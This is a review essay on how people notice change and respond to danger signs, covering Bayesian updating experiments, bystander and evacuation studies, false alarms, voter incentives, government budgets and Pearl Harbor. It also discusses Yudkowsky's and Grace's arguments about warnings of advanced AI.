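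In a third experiment, 50 students were paid nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball, and this time they overreacted overall. They changed their prediction 16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% under Bayes' rule. When the balls gave the weakest evidence of a switch and switches were rarest, students began predicting blue when the chance that the bin had switched was, on average, only 11%. When the evidence was strongest and switches were most common, they began at an average of 90%. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a single blue ball in the second condition can raise the correct probability from 20% to 69%, straight past 50%. But such jumps don't explain why students predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11%.

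Similar participants, shown similar balls, underreacted when they estimated whether conditions had changed and overreacted when they predicted what would come next. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found the same split, with participants underreacting to signals when judging the underlying state and overreacting when revising forecasts of future outcomes. Anyone who claims that people are slow to notice change therefore needs to specify whether those people were judging current conditions or forecasting outcomes. An official might keep believing that nothing fundamental has changed while revising next month's forecast after every piece of news.

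### Practice and rival explanations

Massey and Wu's subjects faced a new combination of numbers in every round, so they had little chance to get used to any one combination. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students a better chance by keeping each student in one of the twelve conditions for all 20 rounds and telling them after every round when the switch had come.

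Practice helped a little. The researchers compared pairs of conditions to see whether underreaction increased with the reliability of the sign and the frequency of change. It did in 43 of 48 comparisons over the whole experiment, and in 40 of 48 over the last four rounds. Only 131 of the 240 students increased their earnings relative to a perfect Bayesian as the experiment went on, which is about the number expected by chance. Most of the learning took place when the sign was highly reliable.

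Li and colleagues explain the uneven progress by suggesting that, instead of using Bayes' rule, people might add a fixed amount to their estimate after each blue ball and subtract a fixed amount after each red one. This simple rule works surprisingly well if the amounts are right. For a blue ball, the best amount is 5 points where the sign is weakest and change rarest, and 58 points where the sign is strongest and change most common. Someone who adds 25 points in both cases will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

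Finding the right amounts is hard when the lesson of one round is wrong for the next. In one round of a middling condition, the best amounts would have earned 22 cents. In other rounds of the same condition, those amounts would have earned between a loss of 64 cents and a gain of 77 cents. Students learned more in conditions where the lessons were consistent from round to round. Li and colleagues also note that the students received immediate and clear feedback, whereas feedback outside the laboratory is often late and ambiguous. A government that meets a new kind of danger once in a generation will learn even less from it than these students did from 20 rounds.

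It is less clear why people neglect the system. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the usual pattern. Their subjects treated a 1% chance of change per draw as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, shrinking a tenfold difference to less than twofold. They also treated a diagnosticity of 1.5 as about 2, and a diagnosticity of 9 as 3.5.

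The journal, *eLife*, published the reviewers' comments with the paper. One reviewer accepted that people distinguish too little between conditions but doubted that the experiment could show why. Some subjects may have ignored the numbers on the screen, and others may have drifted towards the average of the numbers they had seen during the session (about 5% for the chance of change). Subjects might also have avoided confident answers such as 5% or 95%, or discounted extreme probabilities. The reviewer added that people are bad at reasoning with probabilities given as numbers. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu's original experiments had dealt with most of these possibilities. The editors thought this earlier work only partly eased the concern.

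The reply is convincing on the reluctance to give confident answers, since subjects in Massey and Wu's third experiment only had to say red or blue. It is weaker on the drift towards an average, because all of the original subjects saw many different conditions. The students who practised in a single condition are a better test, because they had no range of conditions to average over. They still showed the pattern, though less strongly than the original subjects, so an average picked up during the session may explain part of the effect. The rest could come from a rough idea people already have, from ordinary life, of how often things change.

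The scans cannot settle this, but they suggest that the neglect has two parts. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions reflected how sensitive a person was to the reliability of the sign, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, reflected sensitivity to how often conditions change. Wang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the two sensitivities in participants' answers. Teaching analysts to question the reliability of a source may therefore not lead them to consider how often conditions change.

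### Weak signs and strong signs

If people drift towards a typical value when they judge how reliable a sign is, they should overrate the weakest signs even when conditions cannot change. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with two decks of cards. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and subjects estimated the chance that the card had come from each deck. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest card should have moved the estimate from 50% to barely above 50%, and the strongest should have moved it to about 95%.

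The 500 subjects overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, with the switch at evidence that should move someone from 50% to 64%. According to the formula that fits their answers, a card that should have moved them from 50% to 90% moved them only to about 83%, while one that should have moved them to 52.5% moved them to about 54%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

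Conservatism seemed general for so long partly because researchers rarely tested weak evidence. In a survey of more than 500 experimental treatments from 21 earlier papers, Augenblick and colleagues found none that used evidence weaker than a 60:40 split. Edwards had once tried 55:45, and Massey and Wu point out that his subjects overreacted, but other researchers scarcely pursued the finding.

Subjects also bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. They could buy up to three cards, and most bought at least one even when the cards were too uninformative to be worth the price. When the cards were informative enough to justify buying all three, 81% of subjects bought fewer. Subjects who did better on a short test of careful thinking made smaller errors in both directions, as did those who had completed more rounds.

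An error in a card game for a small prize might disappear when real money is at stake. The researchers tested this in betting and financial markets. Nobody knows how informative each piece of news is in those markets, so they used an implication of Bayes' rule, which is that the total movement in someone's beliefs should on average match the fall in her uncertainty. If the probability implied by a market's prices goes from 50% to 60% and back, twice, it has moved a good deal without any fall in uncertainty. That can happen once by chance, but if it happens regularly, the market is overreacting.

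They applied this test to more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events, and to more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Months before an option expires, a day's news is little guide to where the index will end up, yet the market's implied probabilities kept moving back and forth. In the last two weeks, when the news was much more informative, they moved no more than they should have, and sometimes less. The betting markets behaved in much the same way. This evidence is less exact than the card experiment, because the time remaining is only an indirect measure of how informative the news is, and market prices also reflect people's dislike of risk. But it shows the same pattern among people who had much more at stake than students playing for a bonus.

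The complexity of a situation may also matter. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) model people as simplifying a situation before interpreting it, and the model predicts overreaction in complex environments.

People in these experiments overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted most when the evidence was strong. Because the first signs of a new danger are often weak, this suggests that the usual complaint that people ignore faint early signs is misplaced. The overreaction is small in absolute terms. For example, an estimate might be 54% when it should be 52.5%, which is not enough to cause panic. But the underreaction to strong evidence can be large, and it comes when acting is most likely to be worthwhile.

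### Rare events and fast growth

All these subjects read the odds on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people often judge a danger by what has happened to them so far, and then they tend to give rare events too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one of their problems, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others had to learn about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they wished before making a choice that counted, and 72% of them took it.

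People exploring the buttons typically pressed them about 15 times in all. Someone who tries the gamble seven or eight times has slightly less than a 50% chance of never seeing the big loss. Much of the effect therefore comes from small samples, and people need not have reasoned badly about what they saw. Their mistake was to stop looking so soon and then treat the sample as representative.

The same small risk can thus seem larger to people who read about it than to people who have lived with it. The subjects in the brain scanner read that the chance of a change was 1% but behaved as if it were nearly 4%. A resident who has gone 20 years without a flood may put the chance of a 1-in-100-year flood near zero. Nobody has experienced the danger of a new threat, so specialists who know it from calculations and a public that knows it from daily life could easily start with very different estimates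 of the risk.

People who have noticed a change and believe in it can still underestimate how fast it will grow. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Neither being told about exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their answers.

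Suppose a quantity doubles every four months. In two years it grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expects it to keep rising by 1 every four months, will predict 7 after two years. After eight months she expects 3 and the quantity is 4, a difference she could easily put down to a bad month. Half of the final total arrives in the last four months. If hospitals are full at 64, they are still three-quarters empty eight months earlier, when it is already too late to start any preparation that takes a year.

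Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied this error during an actual emergency in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). They found that in late March 2020, as Covid-19 spread rapidly in the United States, Americans tended to think of its growth as if the same number of cases were added each day. Instructing people to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing. This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, perhaps because the instructions were better or because people try harder when the numbers are about an illness they could catch. However, the study measured people's stated support, which is easier to change than whether they stay at home.

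### What the subjects already knew

Massey and Wu's subjects knew before the first draw that the balls might start coming from a different bin. They also knew what that bin contained, how often switches occurred, and that a blue ball was a sign of a switch. When a threat is new, people disagree about these things, and Massey and Wu do not address how people work them out.

The most serious kind of complacency may be never considering that conditions could change. Bayes' rule implies that someone who gives a shift no chance won't be moved by any number of signs. American officials before Pearl Harbor almost ruled out a Japanese attack on Hawaii. An experiment that begins by explaining the blue bin prevents this failure, because its subjects know from the start that a shift is possible. They also have to give a new estimate after every ball, while a busy minister may go for months without anyone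 asking whether an old assumption still holds.

The experiments could also mislead in the other direction, by making people seem quicker to react than they are outside the laboratory. Telling people that a switch is possible may make them expect one, so some of the overreaction to weak signs might vanish if they had to think of the possibility for themselves. A subject who raises a false alarm loses a few cents, while a government that does so may spend millions and lose the public's trust. Massey and Wu suggest that the cost of changing course could give firms a legitimate reason to react slowly, and that firms may be slow for worse reasons if they have an interest in the old conditions. Their subjects had no stake in the red bin, but a traditional shopkeeper, for example, has more reason than an online retailer to doubt the rise of online shopping.

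They also worked out their answers individually, without having to judge whether the person in the next seat looked worried.

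## How people react to signs of danger when others are present

The psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, white smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. After about four minutes, the smoke was thick enough to blur his vision and interfere with his breathing. The researchers watched through a one-way window to see whether he would report it, and they stopped the experiment if six minutes passed without a report.

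Some students waited alone. Others sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. The rest waited in groups of three, with no actors.

| Who was in the room | Reports of smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, no actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

Only one member of a group needs to report the smoke, so if each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. No one did in five of the eight groups. The experiment was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even if students reported smoke only half the time, whether alone or in a group, five or more of eight groups would stay silent in only about one in 800 such experiments.

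The nine students who stayed in the room with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window. In interviews afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke all said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog that the researchers had pumped in to imitate a city, and two suspected it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Students who reported the smoke were often unsure what it was too, but thought somebody should check. Almost all the students who had been with others said they had paid little or no attention to them.

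### Calm and embarrassment

Someone who sees smoke may stay seated because the calm of others has convinced him that nothing is wrong, or because he still suspects a fire but is afraid of looking silly. Better information about fires might help in the first case, but in the second he needs an excuse to leave.

Pluralistic ignorance can arise when people hide their doubts and take each other's blank faces as a sign that all is well. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland deliberately produced this in *Pluralistic Ignorance* (1987). They gave students an incomprehensible text and told them to come with questions if they had serious trouble understanding it. Nobody came, yet the students tended to assume that the others had understood it better than they had.

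The interviews in the smoke experiment suggest that the students really changed their minds, but people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable. A student who had stayed put out of embarrassment probably wouldn't have wanted to admit it. The students also denied that the others had influenced them, and the figures show that this can't have been true of most of them. Politeness may have added to the delay. Within five seconds, 63% of the students who were alone had noticed the smoke, compared with 26% of those in company, perhaps because people avoid looking around a room full of strangers.

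In *Help in a Crisis* (1976), Latané and Darley used cameras and television screens to try to separate these explanations. While a man appeared to suffer an electric shock, a participant could see another bystander, be seen by that bystander, or both. Seeing the bystander allowed the participant to draw conclusions from his calm, while being seen could make the participant fear embarrassment. Each reduced the help people gave, so neither explanation was sufficient alone, and people helped least when they could both see and be seen.

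Kinateder and Warren ran the closest modern counterpart of the smoke experiment, *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), using a fire alarm instead of smoke. They noted that there had been remarkably few controlled experiments on how people influence each other during an evacuation. Their 150 participants, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, were matching pictures on a screen when a siren and flashing lights went off. In the real room, 17 of 25 people who were alone walked to the exit, compared with 23 of 25 who were with an actor who left and only 3 of 25 who were with an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on working. The pattern was similar in the virtual room, although the companion who stayed had a weaker effect there.

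The participants also rated how much risk they had felt they were in. The ratings did not differ reliably between people whose companion was calm, people whose companion left and people who were alone, and did not help to predict who would leave. This is some evidence against the idea that people stayed because other people's calm had convinced them they were safe. However, the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the participants gave their ratings only after the event, when they may have been justifying what they had done.

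Learning from the calm of others is often sensible. A new employee who hears a bang in a factory should take some comfort if experienced workers ignore it, because they know what the factory usually sounds like. None of the students in the smoke experiment knew more than the others, so three of them staying calm was no better evidence of safety than one.

### When company does not hold people back

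Obvious danger seems to weaken the effect. In an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, 86 people thought they were watching a live video of strangers meeting in the next room. The team concluded that people are likely to help if they see that someone is in serious danger. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a review by Fischer and another group of colleagues, covered studies with more than 7,700 participants. It found that the presence of others generally made people less helpful, but less so in dangerous emergencies. An attack is harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent is.

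In 2019, Richard Philpot and colleagues reported that at least one bystander stepped in during about 90% of the public conflicts they studied on security-camera footage from three countries. According to the podcast Skeptoid, the press widely took this as debunking the bystander effect. But in a crowd of sixteen, somebody will step in 91% of the time even if each person has only a 14% chance of doing so. One person may be enough to stop a fight, but an evacuation is harder because everybody has to leave.

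### Leaving a real disaster

In *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969), Thomas Drabek reported that families warned of the June 1965 Denver flood usually reacted first with disbelief. They then tried to confirm the warning. Some phoned the police or relatives, some went to look at the river, and others heard the news again from friends who called to invite them over. Researchers call this checking and conferring "milling". It corrects errors but takes time, so it is most dangerous when the flood is about to arrive.

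People in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 began to leave sooner than the smoke experiment might suggest. Jason Averill and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed survivors for *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (2005). In the north tower, which the first plane hit, half of the survivors on the lower floors started to leave within about three minutes, and half of those near the impact within about five. Before leaving, many talked to colleagues, collected their belongings or looked for other people.

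People in the south tower had a sign of danger that was weaker and ambiguous, since the fire was in the other building, but thousands of them acted on it with others around them and against official advice. Shortly before the second plane struck, an announcement told them that their tower was secure and that they could return to their offices. Some turned back, but more than 90% of the survivors had started to leave by the time the plane hit. This figure overstates how quickly people reacted, because those who waited too long died and could not be interviewed. Still, about three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor got below it before the second impact.

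The tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan on 11 March 2011 followed two warnings of tsunamis that turned out to be small. In February 2010, after an earthquake in Chile, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast waves of up to three metres on the north-east coast. The highest wave it measured was about 1.2 metres, and the agency apologised. Two days before the 2011 disaster, a smaller earthquake off the same coast caused a tsunami of about half a metre.

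Japanese government agencies later questioned 870 survivors from the three worst-hit prefectures. About 57% left as soon as the shaking stopped, 31% did something else first, and 11% left only when the wave had almost reached them. Of those who did not leave at once, about a fifth went home and another fifth went to find or fetch relatives. Only about one in ten said they delayed because earlier earthquakes had brought no tsunami. That figure may be too low, because people who relied most on past experience were perhaps less likely to survive. Among the survivors, concern for family delayed more people than past earthquakes without a tsunami did. Agreeing in advance where to meet would have helped those delayed by family more than a better forecast.

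The first forecast was also too low. Three minutes after the earthquake, the agency predicted waves of three metres in two of the prefectures and six metres in the third. It later raised the figures to more than ten metres, but the earthquake had cut the power in many places, so some residents never heard the new forecast. A resident who stayed behind a five-metre sea wall because he had heard the three-metre forecast was relying on the warning.

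### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

Tornadoes allow a better test of the "cry wolf" effect, because the United States issues many tornado warnings and records what follows. About three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

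They also found that the benefit of earlier warnings and the harm from extra false alarms were about the same size. The weather service therefore could not reduce casualties just by making its threshold for warnings higher or lower. With a lower threshold, it would warn of more tornadoes, but residents would take each warning less seriously.

Casualty records do not show what people heard or believed. Joseph Trainor and colleagues asked residents directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, as Simmons and Sutter would predict. But residents' impressions of how many warnings were false were unrelated to the actual number. False alarms may affect them indirectly, through neighbours or broadcasters who have stopped reacting strongly to warnings.

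JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who thought more warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Survey answers about what people do in a tornado are less reliable than death counts, but the sample is large enough to cast doubt on any simple claim that false alarms make people complacent.

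In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn varied the number of false alarms in an experiment while keeping everything else the same. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. They trusted and followed the advice less when it had raised many false alarms, but reducing the number slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more, since they could then see that the advice might be sensible even if no ice formed.

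Under Bayes' rule, it is rational to pay somewhat less attention to warnings after false alarms. Suppose it is worth going to the basement whenever the chance of a tornado nearby is above 10%. A family would then be wrong to ignore a siren that is right 25% of the time, but not one that is right 5% of the time. False alarms do seem to reduce trust somewhat, but the evidence doesn't justify officials keeping quiet about a serious danger for fear of being wrong once.

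### The fire-alarm argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) applies the smoke experiment to AI. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do almost any mental work as well as a person.

He points out that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over smoke leave promptly when an alarm sounds. He concludes that they think they are unsure whether there is a fire, but are really worried about how others will see them. An alarm removes this worry by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

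Yudkowsky then argues that no achievement in AI short of AGI will do the same. People can always respond to an impressive result by deciding the task was easier than it looked. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that chess doesn't require much general intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, seemed to him a more worrying sign, but he admitted that nobody could prove it. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. AGI might therefore seem distant to them until shortly before it arrives, just as success seemed distant to some pioneers of flight and nuclear physics.

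Yudkowsky supports this with a story about a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He takes this as a sign that their confidence had been mostly for show. But they may have hesitated out of honest caution, because it is harder to say exactly what AI will be unable to do in two years than to estimate roughly how far off AGI is.

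He advises people to start work on the dangers of AI without waiting for agreement. He offers a test for those who feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone else shares their current estimate of when AGI will arrive and approves of acting on it. If acting would then feel much easier, the timing of AGI was not holding them back.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors don't leave even though an alarm also rings. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait for someone to tell them what to do. She also mentions the Woolworths fire of 1979, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant. Some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before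 leaving, although she isn't sure that this explains the deaths.

In her view, alarms help in several ways, most of which are matters of degree. They wake people who are asleep, give nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement, and make an unpleasant noise. In a school or dormitory, they also bring in an authority that will be annoyed with anyone who stays. The authority can be cautious without embarrassment because it wrote the rule long before there was any smoke. An institution could therefore decide how to respond to a particular sign before the sign appears, when nobody would look frightened for suggesting it.

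Grace also thinks concern normally grows through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and someone gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process without stopping it, and may even help when it restrains people who panic too easily. Each person who leaves also makes leaving less embarrassing for the rest.

Kinateder and Warren's results support Grace on several points. Their alarm was loud and unmistakable, yet only 3 of 25 people left when a single companion stayed calm. Far more should have left if an alarm reliably made it safe to react in front of others. Yudkowsky could answer that a companion who ignores an alarm destroys the agreement that normally makes it work, and that people in a laboratory expect the experimenter to tell them about a real fire. But when the companion walked out, almost everybody followed, as Grace's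 account predicts. The original smoke experiment is better evidence for Yudkowsky. Five of the eight groups had six minutes to start the conversation Grace describes, and none of the five sent anyone for help.

To support her larger claim, Grace lists dangers that people took seriously without any single event that settled the matter, including climate change, damage to the ozone layer, Covid-19 and experiments that combine DNA from different species. A few scientists worried about the DNA experiments first, and others opposed them up to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where researchers discussed safety rules. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about bans on some uses of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. But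 they didn't agree to binding limits until 1987, so the discovery of the hole may still have helped.

The list shows that people can become concerned about a danger without a fire alarm, but not that they usually do so in time. Grace chose dangers that had become well known, so she would have missed any that everybody was too embarrassed to mention. Widespread worry can also come too late or achieve little. Covid-19 prompted much caution and argument, and still killed millions of people.

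### Since ChatGPT

Yudkowsky's prediction that no result would end the argument has held up well. In his essay, he imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, conversed well enough to astonish the public, but many researchers replied that this did not bring AGI much closer. Reactions to the AI incidents of 2026 have also been divided.

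His picture of people sitting silently in the smoke has held up less well. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. After that, a politician or a young researcher could raise the subject with less risk of looking foolish, because they could quote famous people. Two years earlier, Grace had suggested that a public warning from someone like Stephen Hawking would be more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he would be taking responsibility for the judgement.

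But ChatGPT was also a sudden shock, and concern might have grown much more slowly without it. Acting on that concern didn't become much easier, either. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. Someone who signs a warning but keeps doing his job has done less than the actor who walked out of Kinateder and Warren's laboratory, and people watching him may even conclude that the danger isn't urgent.

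Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace can conclude much more from these experiments, because smoke, tornadoes and tsunamis are unlike a new technology. With those dangers, the threat is visible or arrives within hours, and afterwards everyone knows whether the alarm was right. People can learn how often a tornado siren is wrong, but warnings about AGI have no such record. The most important difference is that everybody in the smoke-filled room knew what to do about a fire, whereas people who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to pause its development, regulate it or build it before a rival does.

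## Why governments prepare late

A government full of worried people can still do nothing, because acting on a warning is difficult. Any student in the smoke experiment could have acted by walking out of the room, but a minister who believes a warning has to find money, get the subject onto a crowded agenda, and defend the spending to voters who may never see what it bought.

### What voters reward

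Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for protecting them from natural disasters. They combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage to property and crops. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost a harvest, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties would not be mistaken for effects of spending, and adjusted for national swings.

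When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect even a sixth as large as that of relief, so imprecise data alone can't explain the result.

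Yet preparedness saved more money than it cost. Raising preparedness spending by 1% over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. When Healy and Malhotra included savings in later terms, allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like levees, their estimate rose to about $15 for every dollar spent.

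The $15 is a rough figure. The margin of error on the saving in the first term alone runs from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average, so further spending would save less if the government had already built the most useful defences. But the figure leaves out deaths and injuries. Even the low end of the range suggests the government was spending too little on preparedness, which received $195 million a year, while relief received $3.05 billion.

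Taken literally, these estimates mean that a president who spends $100 million on relief gains about 3,700 votes, while spending it on preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but win him no votes. He might choose preparedness anyway, because he cares about the public or his reputation, but he would give up the votes that relief would have won him. British ministers who wanted to rearm in the 1930s had a similar worry about voters.

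Election data can show that this incentive exists, but not whether presidents act on it. There are some signs that they do. Counties that had given the president's party one percentage point more of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, while preparedness spending followed no such pattern. Officials at one regional office of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, also told Healy and Malhotra that the shift towards relief came partly from criticism of the poor help given to victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

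The reason voters ignore preparedness is less clear. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than the rest, which suggests the problem isn't that voters credit the wrong president for projects that take ten years. Large projects also earned no more votes than small ones. The best clue is that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and not, for example, money for clearing debris. They might also reward preparedness money paid to individuals, such as a cheque for storm shutters, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to tell from these data.

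The results also don't prove that voters are foolish, because voters can see how well a president handles a flood, but nobody can see a flood that a levee prevented.

A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In January 2005, experts described the poor flood defences in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, most of them in places that would gain little from it. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there gave hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, and some repairs had been finished by then, so part of the drop may have been sensible. But efforts to protect the city had lagged after an earlier disaster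 too. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government began a project to strengthen the city's defences, due for completion in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the project was unfinished when Katrina struck.

### Small changes and sudden large ones

In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) studied changes across the whole American federal budget. They calculated the annual percentage change, after inflation, in each of about 60 categories of spending over some 50 years.

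The traditional theory, called incrementalism, is that officials start with last year's budget and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that budget changes should then follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the actual budgets, tiny changes were more common than a bell curve predicts, moderate ones were rarer, and very large ones were far more common. Suppose the standard deviation of the changes were ten percentage points. On a bell curve, a spending category would then grow or shrink by more than half about once in 1.7 million cases. Sixty categories over 50 years give only 3,000 cases, so there should be no changes that large, but the budgets contained many.

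One explanation for late preparation is limited attention. Suppose a ministry is responsible for 50 dangers, each growing by 4% a year, but has time to review only two of them properly each year. With annual reviews, every budget would rise by 4% a year. Instead, each budget stays flat for about 24 years while the danger grows, then has to rise by 167% when it is reviewed. This can happen even if officials respond sensibly to every danger they review. In practice, governments also don't review dangers in a fixed order. They review a danger when something frightening happens, as they did with AI after the release of ChatGPT, and this can delay the review of another.

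Preparedness for natural disasters seems to have lost funding to counterterrorism after 11 September 2001. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on it fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. With grants to fire departments included, most of them connected with terrorism, total spending on disaster preparedness more than doubled between the same periods. The government had therefore cut spending on preparing for hurricanes before Katrina struck in 2005.

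A government may discuss a threat for years before its spending reflects the concern, because acting usually requires more people to agree than talking does. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009) and found that resistance to change grew at later stages of policymaking in all three. A single member of parliament can ask a question about a new danger, but changing the law takes a majority, and changing the budget usually means another department loses money.

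The attention theory was popular for some time before anyone directly tested its central claim, that politicians ignore information that arrives slowly and then react when a lot arrives at once. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) did so in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, using American news coverage and hearings in Congress. They found that an additional news story did more to prompt hearings during a "media storm", a sudden surge in coverage of a subject, than at other times. This supports the claim, but hearings cost much less than preparations such as levees, so the finding may not apply to those.

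The budget figures are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. Some kinds of spending are steady and others volatile. If a researcher pools them, the combined figures will contain too many tiny changes and too many huge ones for a single bell curve, even if each category follows its own bell curve. The world also changes abruptly, so a defence budget that doubles when a war begins may be a prompt response to a danger that didn't exist the year before. Showing that a government was late requires knowing how large the danger was in each of the quiet years, which budgets don't record.

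### Warnings inside intelligence services

Even intelligence services, whose job is to pay attention to threats, can overlook them because they receive far more alarming information than they can use, and most of it is misleading.

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines why the United States was unprepared in December 1941 although its codebreakers could read secret Japanese diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter argued that true signs of the attack were hard to pick out from what she called noise, the many signs that pointed elsewhere or to nothing. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. In hindsight the request looks like part of a plan to bomb them, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Panama, San Diego, Seattle and Manila, so an officer who read it had little reason to single out Hawaii.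 The evidence was also divided among different agencies, and bureaucracy and secrecy slowed them in sharing it.

The historian David Kahn later disagreed with Wohlstetter. He thought the main problem was too few true signs rather than too much noise, since no message the Americans had decoded mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Wohlstetter was right, the Americans needed better analysts and fewer barriers between agencies. But even perfect analysis could have missed the attack if Kahn was right, and they should have spent the money on spies and patrol aircraft.

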